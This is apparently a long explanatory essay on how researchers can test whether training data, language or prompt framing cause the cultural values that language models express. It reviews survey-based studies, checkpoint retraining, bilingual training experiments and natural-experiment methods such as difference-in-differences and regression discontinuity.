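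The scoring could have exaggerated the label effects, because the judge models were given each user's country. They might have scored the same advice as more collectivist for a Nigerian user than for an American one. Nigeria provides a check on this because Jeripity Venkata used English as Nigeria's local language, so the unlabelled Nigerian and American prompts were identical. The judges gave the Nigerian answers an average of 4.17 and the American ones 4.23, which suggests that being given the country made little difference to their scores. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt lowered the score to about 3.8, so at least in this case the label seems to have changed the advice itself.

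The language comparison could also be skewed if the judges score Hindi text differently from English text when the advice is the same. Jain and Chopra, who used a model to judge the quality of answers, checked for this by translating some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. Jeripity Venkata recommends native speakers as judges in future work. He used Google Translate for the prompts, so some differences between languages may come from the translations.

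### Language or explicit framing?

Two larger survey projects found that telling a model whose perspective to take works better than changing the language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions from two international values surveys to ten models in 11 languages. In some prompts they added an instruction to reply from the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction brought them closer to real respondents' answers in the country concerned. Giving the instruction in the local language worked no better than giving it in English.

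Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern when they gave one of the same surveys to six models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They added up the distances between each model's scores and the published Chinese scores. Compared with plain English prompts, prompting in Chinese reduced the total distance by 15%, and telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people reduced it by 30%. Doing both reduced it by only 22%.

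If the models had learned Chinese values mainly from Chinese text and could express them best in Chinese, we would expect the combination to work best. The results suggest instead that English prompts can elicit much of what the models have learned about national values. But as with Lu and colleagues' cultural prompt, the results do not show who wrote the text the models learned from.

Framing also has limits. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that all ten models, wherever their developers were based, remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown told eight models to answer as people from six countries. When answering as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France.

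Both of Luther and Brown's studies included DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. In the bilingual study, these models were closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and framing. In the other study, Luther and Brown infer that a model's values reflect biases in its training data rather than its country of origin. The results count against a simple rule that Chinese companies make models with Chinese values. But the researchers did not compare different training data, and post-training that rewarded a similar style of answer could produce the same result.

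The exact distances should also be treated with caution. The survey's formulas include constants that set the level of each score. According to the preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), absolute comparisons are impossible because the constants behind the published national scores are unreported. Luther and Brown chose their own constants to centre the models' scores. Their two studies disagreed about whether DeepSeek-V3 or V3.1 was closer to the United States. In the bilingual study, V3 was 68.5 points away and V3.1 was 76.25, but in the other study the distances were 97.1 and 52.13.

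### Placebos and other controls

A cultural cue also adds words to a prompt, and almost any added words can change a model's answers. To allow for this, researchers can compare the cue with a placebo, such as a random string of letters or an irrelevant sentence. One placebo isn't enough, because its effect could be unusually large or small. Suppose a researcher tries 20 irrelevant sentences and one cultural sentence. If the cultural sentence were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest shift.

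In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues compared cultural prompts with random strings. According to Jain and Chopra's summary, the random strings could change answers about as much as the cultural prompts did. The *LLMs and Cultural Values* preprint reports that only GPT-4, of the four models Mukherjee and colleagues tested, varied as expected. Many earlier demonstrations of cultural prompting did not include random strings as a control, so some of the shifts they reported may have had little to do with culture.

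Jain and Chopra ran their own version of the experiment with Qwen3-14B, using factual questions about different cultures. Adding random strings made the model less accurate, but the choice of string made little difference (p = 0.80). Accuracy varied much more between languages (p ≈ 0.00000001). This suggests that, in this model, the effect of language on cultural knowledge was more than a reaction to stray text. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for values.

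A harder test uses a meaningful cue that has nothing to do with nationality. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer a values survey as people in 234 different occupations, and placed the answers on a map that groups countries by their values. Most answers stayed in or near the Western part of the map, but those given as auditors and insurance underwriters were close to the Confucian countries, while those given as librarians and dancers were closer to Protestant Europe. Real auditors and dancers may well have different values, so these cues are not pure placebos. Still, the result shows that a prompt can move a model's answers towards East Asia on such a map without mentioning Asia.

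Researchers also need to vary how questions are worded and the order of the questions and answer options. The *LLMs and Cultural Values* preprint cites evidence that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Hu and colleagues cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), among others, for the finding that format changes can affect models' answers more than culture affects people's answers. If so, a difference between languages that appears with only one format is weak evidence about culture.

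An earlier study, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), was more encouraging. It varied the prompts and the order of the questions, and found that each model expressed fairly consistent values within one language, though these could differ between Chinese and English. However, models of different sizes from the same family differed more than models from different families. Developers usually train the different sizes in a family on much the same text, so models can differ in their apparent values for reasons other than their corpus.

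Translation can change the meaning of a question, even in professional surveys. One question in the World Values Survey concerns "having casual sex". *LLMs and Cultural Values* translated the official German and Arabic versions back into English. The German version referred to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version referred to sex outside marriage. A model that disapproved more in Arabic might simply be answering a different question. The study nevertheless kept the official wording.

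Repeated sampling shows how much of a difference could be random variation. The same researchers asked each question up to 12 times under each condition, with two temperature settings and with or without a short system prompt. On average, 87% of a model's answers matched its most common answer, but only 76% did for Llama 3.1.

Missing answers can also distort a comparison. When told to answer from a human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but only 36% of the time in Persian. Comparing average answers would therefore mix differences in values with differences in which questions the model gave usable answers to. Without that instruction, even the usable answers were not always about human values. Asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that as an artificial intelligence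 it did not need any. The researchers therefore excluded prompts without a stated perspective from their main analysis. If a model answers as a person more often in one language than in another, that difference in role can look like a difference in values.

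## Can the training data itself be randomised?

An experimenter can randomly choose which text a model gets in a new training run. Nobody can do this for GPT-4 or ERNIE, because OpenAI and Baidu chose their corpora long ago, and no prompt experiment can show how a model would have answered after training on different text. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Z., 2025) compares the finished GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot without varying either corpus, yet it attributes value differences between them to their corpora and describes language models as "statistical mirrors of their cultural corpora".

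### Three ways to vary the text

The most direct but most expensive method is to train models from scratch on corpora d1 and d0, with several seeds for each. This estimates the training-data effect as defined earlier, including what happens when a model never sees the content. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues used this method in 2023 to study factual questions, removing every document that mentioned certain pairs of terms (30% of the dataset) and training a new model on the rest.

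Continued pretraining trains a finished model on additional text, and fine-tuning trains it on a small set of chosen examples. Both take little compute, but neither can remove what the model has already learned.

Nadkarni and colleagues retrain from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), a method that falls between these two. It requires the original documents in their original order and the training software's internal settings at the checkpoint, and few developers publish all of these.

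| Method | What the comparison shows | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | How a model would behave if it had never seen the text | A full training run for each corpus and seed | Usually affordable only for small models |
| Retraining from a checkpoint | How it would behave if one stretch of training had used other text | A short stretch of training per run | Earlier text stays the same, and later training may undo the change |
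| Continued pretraining or fine-tuning | What extra text does to a finished model | Sometimes hours on one processor | The text arrives last, unlike most cultural text in a real corpus |

### Retraining from a checkpoint, step by step

Nadkarni and colleagues studied how models learn facts, using versions of OLMo 2 (a predecessor of Olmo 3) with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, or weights. The study had five steps.

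1. They selected facts, such as the capital of France, that the model first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right at later ones. This reduced the risk of choosing lucky guesses.
2. They searched the batch of text just before that checkpoint for documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France".
3. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones from the next batch, nearly always of exactly the same length in tokens.
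4. They returned to the checkpoint before the batch and trained on the altered version, keeping the other documents in the same order.
5. They compared the resulting model with the original on the selected facts, and on all the other facts as a control.

They trained on each altered batch five times and repeated the training on the original batch. The results varied even when the starting weights, the text and its order were the same, which they attribute to dividing the work between processors. The variation could be large. In a later study, they selected multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, but when they retrained it on exactly the same text, it got only 78% to 90% of them right. Without those repeat runs, they might have attributed the whole drop in accuracy to the altered documents.

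The matched documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of a batch. Replacing them lowered accuracy on the selected facts and barely affected the others, so the documents contributed to learning. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for that type of fact. If the model had learned the facts only from those documents, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned the facts from earlier batches or by connecting information across documents.

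Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the batch. A change that large also alters the batch's topics and vocabulary, so it is harder to tell which part of the change mattered.

The gender-bias study used a smaller edit. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They selected pairs of sentences in which a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and incorrectly when it did not. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in training documents that mentioned those professions. This affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens.

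Swapping the pronouns reduced the bias in both models, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. The samples were small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs per test. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the documents they could identify do not fully explain either the models' biases or the facts the models learned.

The same method could test a claim about culture, but finding the right documents would be harder. Even for factual questions, GPT-5 classified only 10% to 61% of the sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. Attitudes to family duty have no pair of names to search for, such as "Paris" and "France". A search for "filial piety" would find an American textbook on Chinese consumers and miss a story about a son who turns down a job abroad to stay near his parents. If removing the matched documents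 changed nothing, that could mean that text expressing the attitude had no effect, or that the search had missed most of it.

### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models from scratch to test whether learning another language changes how a model represents English concepts. All the models had 310 million parameters and the same design, tokeniser and training procedure. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

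The researchers used the numbers a model computes internally when it processes a word to place 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism or white versus red. A wedding dress might be closer to red in a model that had also learned Chinese. Separately trained models arrange these numbers differently, so the researchers first aligned each pair of models using 3,000 other English words.

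If a bilingual model is trained on as much English as an English-only model, it gets more training overall, but if their total training is equal, it gets less English. No single comparison avoids both problems, so the researchers compared the models both ways, with the same English documents and again with different ones. They also measured how much English-only models differed from each other when only the seed changed, and subtracted the average of those differences.

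| Matched on | English documents | Median difference beyond seed variation | Average difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 | 3.20 |

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than the average difference between seeds, but only by 7% to 17% more. With the amount of English matched, this extra difference was about as large as the standard deviation of the seed comparisons (0.18), which came from only three pairs of models. The consistency across eight languages is better evidence, although the eight results are not independent, because the researchers compared all the bilingual models with the same English-only ones.

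A placebo test showed that the effect was not specifically cultural. The researchers also measured 100 common physical terms, including parts of the body. These shifted by an average of 0.483 beyond seed variation, compared with 0.386 for the main set of concepts. If they had tested only words about religion and family, they could easily have mistaken a general change in the model for a cultural one.

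The experiment also used only one seed for each bilingual condition, and the mixture of subtitles, children's books and other sources varied by language. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos point out that they measured internal representations and did not test whether the models' answers changed. Their results are evidence that a second language affects how a model processes English, which is the assumption behind case C in the earlier table of invented scores. The results don't show that the model absorbs the values of that language's speakers.

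### Cultural knowledge and cultural values

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large Llama model play pairs of characters from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, in situations such as a tourist asking a security guard for directions. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the conversations and on explanations of what the speakers intended, some of which mentioned cultural expectations. They measured the fine-tuned models' answers.

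They tested the models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey. They told each model to answer as people with the ages, occupations and other characteristics of real respondents, and compared the model's answers with the survey's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five countries. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

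| Additional training | Divergence from survey answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Conversations about culture based on Wikipedia | 0.601 |
| Role-played conversations about cultural facts | 0.613 |
| Single maths questions | 0.590 |
| Maths conversations | 0.582 |
| Longer maths conversations | 0.604 |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 |
| Explanations of intentions only | 0.604 |
| Social conversations and explanations | 0.511 |

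Cultural knowledge alone did not bring the model closer to the survey answers. Two of the three sets of maths examples brought it slightly closer, though they had no obvious connection with social values. The maths results therefore show how much almost any further training can shift the measure. The combination of social conversations and explanations had a much larger effect than any of these, so the general effect of further training probably doesn't explain all of it.

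The cause is less clear. When generating the conversations, Liu and colleagues gave the larger model descriptions of each country, such as "highly hierarchical" for China. Some of these came from a cultural map based on the World Values Survey, so the training conversations may have included information about the survey's results. The amount of text also varied, with 200 Wikipedia-based conversations and 509 social ones. Liu and colleagues report one figure for each type of training, with no measure of variation between seeds. The experiment therefore shows only that these small sets of factual conversations did not affect this model's values, not that cultural knowledge never does.

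The conversations were also a language model's portrayal of how Chinese or Mexican people behave. Native raters generally found samples acceptable, but even a successful result would not show what happens when a model is trained on text that people in those countries wrote for one another. In a 2024 experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned models on existing text in several languages, including news and the Bible. This changed the values that the models expressed, but did not reliably move them towards a particular culture.

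### Bundled treatments

If a researcher trains ten models on Chinese text and ten on English text, and randomly assigns the corpus for each run, any reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the corpus. But the corpora may differ in values, language, topics and style all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

Political scientists have faced the same problem in experiments on people. They can randomise which speech a voter reads, but they want to know the effect of one feature of the speech, such as an appeal to patriotism. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls such features *latent treatments* and draws on work by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer to explain when researchers can estimate their effects. Broadly, any other features that affect the voter's response must be unrelated to the feature of interest. If the patriotic speeches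 are also shorter, and voters prefer short speeches, the estimate will include the effect of length.

For a training corpus, let V be the strength of the interdependent values in the text and U a single measure of everything else about it. If the effects simply add up, the expected difference between the two groups of models is

β(V1 − V0) + γ(U1 − U0)

where the subscripts refer to corpora d1 and d0, and β and γ are the effects of a one-unit change in V and U. The cultural hypothesis concerns the first term, but the experiment estimates the sum. To isolate the first term, researchers need corpora in which U is the same, or evidence that it has no effect on the outcome.

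Translation can keep more of U constant. A researcher could translate Chinese family blogs into English and compare them with English family blogs, so that both groups of models train on English. The blogs would still differ in topics, names and places, and translated prose has its own style. The researcher could also train one group on the Chinese originals and the other on the translations, which would test the effect of the language while holding most of the content fixed, though no translation is exact.

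Researchers can also match the topics, for example by pairing Chinese and English news reports about the same event, or advice columns about the same problem. Differences in style and writing quality remain, and matching removes any effect that a culture has through its choice of topics.

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) shows another way to match texts. The experimenters divided existing Arabic, Japanese and Chinese datasets into subsets of equal size that scored high or low on a combination of linguistic features. They then fine-tuned models on these and on random subsets of the same data. Because the subsets came from the same source, the language and the broad type of text stayed the same. But each score combined several features, so even a clear difference would not show which feature was responsible. The experiment also measured performance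 on cultural benchmarks rather than the values a model expresses.

Minimal edits to the training texts keep the most other factors constant. A researcher could adapt the pronoun study's method by taking a story about a woman with a job offer abroad and changing only whether she accepts it or stays near her parents. The topic, style and language would be almost identical in both versions. The edit could still introduce other differences, for example if the new ending fits the rest of the story badly. This approach also tests a much narrower claim, since one attitude is only a small part of a culture. A very small edit may also have no measurable effect.

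Researchers can also break the association between features such as language and attitude by building a corpus for each combination. Two languages (Chinese and English) and two attitudes (favouring the family and favouring personal goals) give four corpora. Researchers can then average the effect of the attitude over both languages, much as survey researchers do when they vary several features of an imaginary candidate independently.

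### An experiment on one cultural hypothesis

A study of English grammar offers a useful template for such an experiment. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" and avoid "donated the library the books", though nobody tells them it is wrong. One theory is that they learn this by repeatedly hearing the first form where the second would also have made sense. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this idea in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters.

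They measured how much more surprising the unusual form was to the model than the usual one, in bits per word. A positive change in the table means the model's preference for the usual form became stronger.

| Condition | Fine-tuning text | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Three times as much of the usual form | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Equal amounts of both forms | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Three times as much of the unusual form | −0.29 |
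| Control | Balanced text for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.07. The preference barely changed for verbs outside the experiment. The amplified and reversed conditions moved the preference in opposite directions, so further training alone cannot explain the effect.

The reversed condition weakened the preference less than the attenuated one did, although it should have weakened it more if the model simply tracked frequencies. Guo and colleagues focus on the larger effect of the amplified condition, which their theory predicts. They acknowledge that the original training text already favoured the usual form, which could also explain the imbalance. A cultural experiment could have the same problem, because a model that already tends to give individualistic advice may not respond equally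 to text favouring and text opposing such advice.

Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether training a model on text about people who put family before personal goals makes it more likely to recommend doing so. The experimenter could write thousands of short stories in which someone has to choose between the two, each with two versions that differ only in the ending. A matched set of neutral stories would use the same characters and settings but involve an unrelated choice, such as which route to take to work. Half the stories would be written in Chinese and half in English, and translators would translate each into the other language.

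Every model in the main experiment would train on the same number of added stories, which would replace a fixed 1% of the ordinary text. The dose, which would vary between models, is the share of these stories that involve a family conflict. Because the total is constant, a larger dose would not add stories.

| Condition | Share of added stories with a family conflict | Family endings to personal endings |
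|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 0% | None |
| Amplified | 10%, 50% or 100% | 3 to 1 |
| Balanced | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Reversed | 10%, 50% or 100% | 1 to 3 |

This gives eight versions of the training text in each language, or 16 in total. With five seeds each, the experiment needs 80 training runs. Another five runs without added stories would show whether adding stories has an effect of its own.

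Five seeds may not be enough. Suppose models trained on the same text differ by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in how often they recommend the family option. With five runs per condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 4.4 points. With ten, it is about 2.8. A small pilot would show how much the models actually vary. The runs should also start from several independently trained models if possible, because results from a single checkpoint may depend on that checkpoint's peculiarities.

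All the models should then go through identical post-training, with the same examples in the same order. The experimenter would test them before and after to see whether any effect of the stories survives in the finished chatbot. Experiments that vary the post-training data test something else.

The main outcome would be the percentage of new dilemmas for which the model recommends the family option. These should differ from the stories in wording and situation, so that the model cannot simply repeat an ending. The experimenter would ask them in both Chinese and English, then compare the gap between the two languages in the amplified models with the gap in the neutral models. This comparison, which is missing from Lu and colleagues' experiment, would show how much this particular text changes the gap. If English stories widened the gap as much as their Chinese translations did, it would be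 hard to argue that the content had to come from Chinese-language text.

The models should also complete tasks that the stories are not supposed to affect. These placebo outcomes could include arithmetic, estimates of objects' weights and agreement with statements unrelated to values. The absurd syllogisms would also be a useful placebo outcome, because the hypothesis concerns social orientation and makes no prediction about cognitive style.

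If the hypothesis is right, the amplified models will recommend the family option more often than the neutral ones, and the reversed models less often, with larger effects at higher doses. The balanced models show the effect of text that raises the conflict without favouring either side. If the amplified and reversed models both recommend the family option more often, the topic of the stories probably matters more than the attitude they express. If arithmetic performance also changes, the stories may have affected the models more generally.

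### From small models to commercial systems

Most of these experiments used models that were far smaller than commercial chatbots and trained on much less text. The *Double Trouble* models processed at most about 98 million tokens, whereas Apertus was trained on roughly 150,000 times as many. A larger corpus is more likely to contain similar stories already, so adding more of them may change the model less.

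The effect of replacing training documents does not consistently grow or shrink with model size. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that a keyword search had matched to science exam questions, accuracy fell by 41.5 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 30.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter one. On a broader set of questions, it fell by 13.8 points in the smaller model and 38.0 in the larger. The experiments also differed in how much text they replaced and at what stage of training, so model size may not explain these differences.

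Models of similar size can also respond differently to the same text. Liu and colleagues' full method reduced the divergence from survey answers by 0.090 for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.005 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it increased the divergence by 0.006 for a Qwen model of that size. The detailed comparison of kinds of training text, including the cultural-knowledge conditions, used Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had responded most strongly to the full method.

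A separate difficulty is that fine-tuning adds the text last, which may exaggerate the effect of similar text scattered through pretraining. Fine-tuning may also understate that effect, if a finished model has tendencies that a small addition cannot shift. Nadkarni and colleagues instead changed text very early, when the models were improving fastest, and did not follow the altered models to the end of training. In the study of Chinese state media, researchers also trained a Llama 2 model further on state news, and their result raises the same question about timing.

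A direct way to study these differences is to repeat an experiment with models of several sizes, and with the text placed at several points in training. In a part of their research that did not change the training text, Guo and colleagues compared six models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and found that the correlation with human judgements about verbs rose smoothly with size, from 0.52 to 0.78. If the effect of the family stories followed an equally regular pattern, researchers would have some basis for predicting it in a larger model. If the effect changed direction between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, researchers could infer little about GPT from a result at either size.

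Even if we could reliably predict the effect of adding these stories to a corpus, we would still need to know whether OpenAI's corpus contained enough similar text to explain the slogans that GPT recommends in Chinese. Outsiders cannot inspect that corpus, so the experiments are more useful for testing whether a proposed cause can produce a cultural difference than for showing that it did so in a particular commercial model.

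## Which natural experiments could stand in for random assignment?

Outsiders can't randomise what OpenAI or Baidu trains on, but they can sometimes use a *natural experiment*. In a natural experiment, a government, a company or a technical rule changes one group's circumstances and leaves a comparable group alone, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. This can give a causal estimate without anyone's cooperation, but only if the assignment was close to random, which researchers have to argue case by case.

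### Two state farms in Ningxia

Psychologists have used a natural experiment to study what causes differences in social orientation and cognitive style. The *rice theory* holds that growing paddy rice made some cultures more collectivist, because rice needs about twice as much labour as wheat and neighbours have to share irrigation water. Southern China mostly grows rice and northern China mostly grows wheat, but the two regions also differ in climate and history.

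In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, Talhelm and Dong (2024) found two places without most of those differences. In the 1950s, the Chinese government founded two state farms, Lianhu and Qukou, 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. Lianhu grows rice. Most of Qukou lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high for cheap irrigation, so it grows wheat.

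The government sent veterans, young people from cities and other citizens to both farms with little regard for their preferences. *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat*, an account by one of the researchers, calls this "practical (but not intentional) random assignment". The farms' records support that description. In 1960, officials split young people arriving from Zhejiang, a rice-growing province, almost equally between the two farms. Only one of the 234 farmers whom Talhelm and Dong tested in 2017 was born in a province that mainly grows rice.

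The farmers completed three tasks. They drew circles for themselves and other people, and the researchers measured how much larger they drew their own circle. They decided how much to reward or punish a friend and a stranger who had been honest or dishonest in a business deal. They also did a pairing task like the one Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and ERNIE, such as matching a rabbit with either a carrot or a cat. The table shows how the rice farmers differed from the wheat farmers after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. The correlation r would be 0 if the farm made no difference.

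| Task | Rice farmers compared with wheat farmers | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing themselves and family | Drew themselves less large | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Drawing themselves and friends | No clear difference | 0.07 | 0.377 |
| Rewarding and punishing | Favoured the friend more | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Pairing things | Paired more by relationship | 0.15 | 0.025 |

The pairing task's evidence on cognitive style is the least secure of the three positive results. Without adjustment, r was only 0.04 (p = 0.520). Talhelm and Dong did not preregister their analyses, so readers cannot tell whether they would have chosen this adjustment before seeing the data. The differences were also smaller than those between whole regions or countries. For example, the difference in favouring friends was about half the gap earlier research found between the United States and Singapore.

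### Two farms are only two units

The main problem with this design is that it has only one unit on each side, which adding more farmers would not have solved. Comparisons of two models have the same problem. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) make this objection to a Thai trial that offered a treatment for depression at one hospital and usual care at another, with 41 patients at each. They conclude that such results show associations and are not evidence of causation.

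A permutation test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, shows why. With two farms, there are only two ways to assign rice and wheat, and both give a difference of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is 1 whatever the farmers answer. With three farms of each kind, there are 20 possible assignments, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. With four of each, there are 70, and the lowest is about 0.03. *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, a guide to evaluating public-health programmes, therefore treats trials with fewer than four clusters per group as too small for an informative statistical comparison.

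Talhelm and Dong calculate their p-values with individual farmers as the units. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of being sent to Lianhu instead of Qukou, since officials assigned people to farms without regard to their backgrounds. Attributing the effect to rice is harder, because anything else that happened at only one of the farms could also explain it. Talhelm and Dong rule out some other explanations. For example, the same state body ran both farms, and the farms began letting families keep their own profits within months of each other. But a popular manager or a long-running feud at one farm could also have changed how people there treated friends and strangers.

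One of their other findings fits both explanations. About 38% of the participants from the rice farm had grown no rice that year because a water shortage had forced the farm to rotate its crops. The amount of rice each person grew did not predict their answers. Talhelm and Dong infer that the whole community shares the culture and that it lasts longer than a season's work. But the amount each person grew would also not have predicted their answers if something other than rice had made the farms different.

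The differences went in the direction the rice theory predicted, which counts in its favour, since an unrelated accident could as easily have made the wheat farmers more collectivist. But the three tasks aren't three independent confirmations, because one event that drew a community closer together could have affected the results on all of them.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

If researchers have measurements from before the treatment as well as after it, they can allow for lasting differences between the groups. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much each group changed:

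(treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot. Its training data now includes a large archive of Chinese family-advice columns, but the Korean text has not changed. Researchers give both versions the same dilemmas and record how often each recommends putting family first.

| Language of the questions | Old version | New version | Change |
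|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 52% | 66% | +14 points |
| Korean | 40% | 47% | +7 points |

The estimated effect of the archive on the Chinese answers is 14 − 7 = 7 points. Subtracting the 7-point rise in Korean accounts for everything else that changed, such as post-training that favoured family-minded advice in every language. The Chinese answers started 12 points higher, but the estimate only requires that they would also have risen by 7 points without the archive, an assumption called *parallel trends*.

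That assumption would fail if the company had also added new post-training examples only in Chinese. The estimate would also be wrong if the archive affected the Korean answers, which is plausible because *Double Trouble* presents evidence that learning one language can change how a model represents another. If the archive caused 3 of the 7 points of change in Korean, only 4 would have occurred without it, and the true effect on the Chinese answers would be 10 points instead of 7.

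Researchers can partly check for parallel trends by testing several earlier versions of the chatbot. If the Chinese and Korean scores moved together across those versions, a sudden divergence would be more convincing. Even so, an update is only one event, and it changes many things at once.

### Using the order of the training text

One way around the shortage of units is to study passages of text instead of whole models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) does this to measure memorisation, defined as how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict it. The study used Pythia, an older family of eight English-language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published the training text and copies of the models saved every 1,000 training steps.

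The developers had shuffled the text, so chance decided when each passage came up. Lesci and colleagues sampled about 14,300 passages from the training text and another 2,000 that the models never trained on. They then measured how much probability each saved copy assigned to every passage. For passages used at step g, the estimated memorisation at a later step c is

[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

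where Y is the average logarithm of the probability, g−1 is the last measurement before the model trained on the passages, and ∞ marks the passages it never trained on. If the first group improved by 30 units and the second by 25, memorisation would be 5 units. The other 25 reflect the model's general improvement at predicting English.

Here, parallel trends means that if the model had not trained on the passages, they would have become easier to predict at the same rate as the unseen ones. Shuffling makes this assumption plausible, but it could fail if the two groups contained different kinds of text that the model learned to predict at different speeds. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

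Larger models memorised more, and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten much of the early text, and passages seen near the end had the largest remaining effect. An earlier analysis by Pythia's developers found that a passage's position in the training order made no difference. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the two analyses disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods. If attitudes behave like memorised passages, the same cultural text would have more effect near the end of training, but the experiment didn't test this.

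To study cultural behaviour with this method, researchers would have to measure a different outcome, such as how often each saved copy recommends the family option when asked for advice. But the passages would then no longer be separate units, because a story from any part of the corpus could influence the advice, and no dilemma would be completely untreated.

Researchers could get around this by matching texts to dilemmas on the same subject. Suppose one stretch of training happened to contain unusually many stories about people who turn down jobs abroad, but the usual number about arranged marriages. Researchers could then compare how the model's answers to dilemmas about each subject changed over that stretch. Parallel trends would mean that, without the extra job stories, both sets of answers would have changed by the same amount.

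Shuffling makes this comparison fairer, but it also leaves little difference between the stretches of training being compared. Pythia trained on 1,024 passages at each step, or about a million between saved copies. If 1% of all passages expressed a particular attitude, a typical stretch between saved copies would contain about 10,240 of them, give or take 100. A 1% difference in the number of such passages is unlikely to have a measurable effect. Developers make much larger changes when they alter the training mixture on purpose, as the Apertus team did for the last stage of pretraining, but then many kinds of text change at once.

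### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Sometimes a strict rule decides who gets a treatment. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam, the students who scored 79 and 80 are probably much alike. A jump in later earnings at 80 would be good evidence that the scholarship affected earnings. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, works only if the outcome would change smoothly across the cutoff without the treatment. It can fail if people manipulate their scores to reach the cutoff, or if another rule uses the same cutoff.

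*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study tokenisers. A common procedure for building a tokeniser's vocabulary starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the two pieces that most often occur next to each other and adds their combination as a new piece. It stops after adding a preset number of pieces, such as 32,000. The researchers ran the procedure past that point to see which pieces would have come next. A string of letters ranked just inside the cutoff gets its own token, whereas a similarly common string just outside takes two.

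They looked at about 5,000 strings around the cutoff and fitted the equation

Y = f(r) + ψW

where Y is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a string in the places where it occurs, r is the string's rank, and f is a smooth trend. W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it does not, so ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those without. The difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, a factor of 2.7. The difference was no smaller than in a model with 340 million parameters, and it did not shrink as training went on. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

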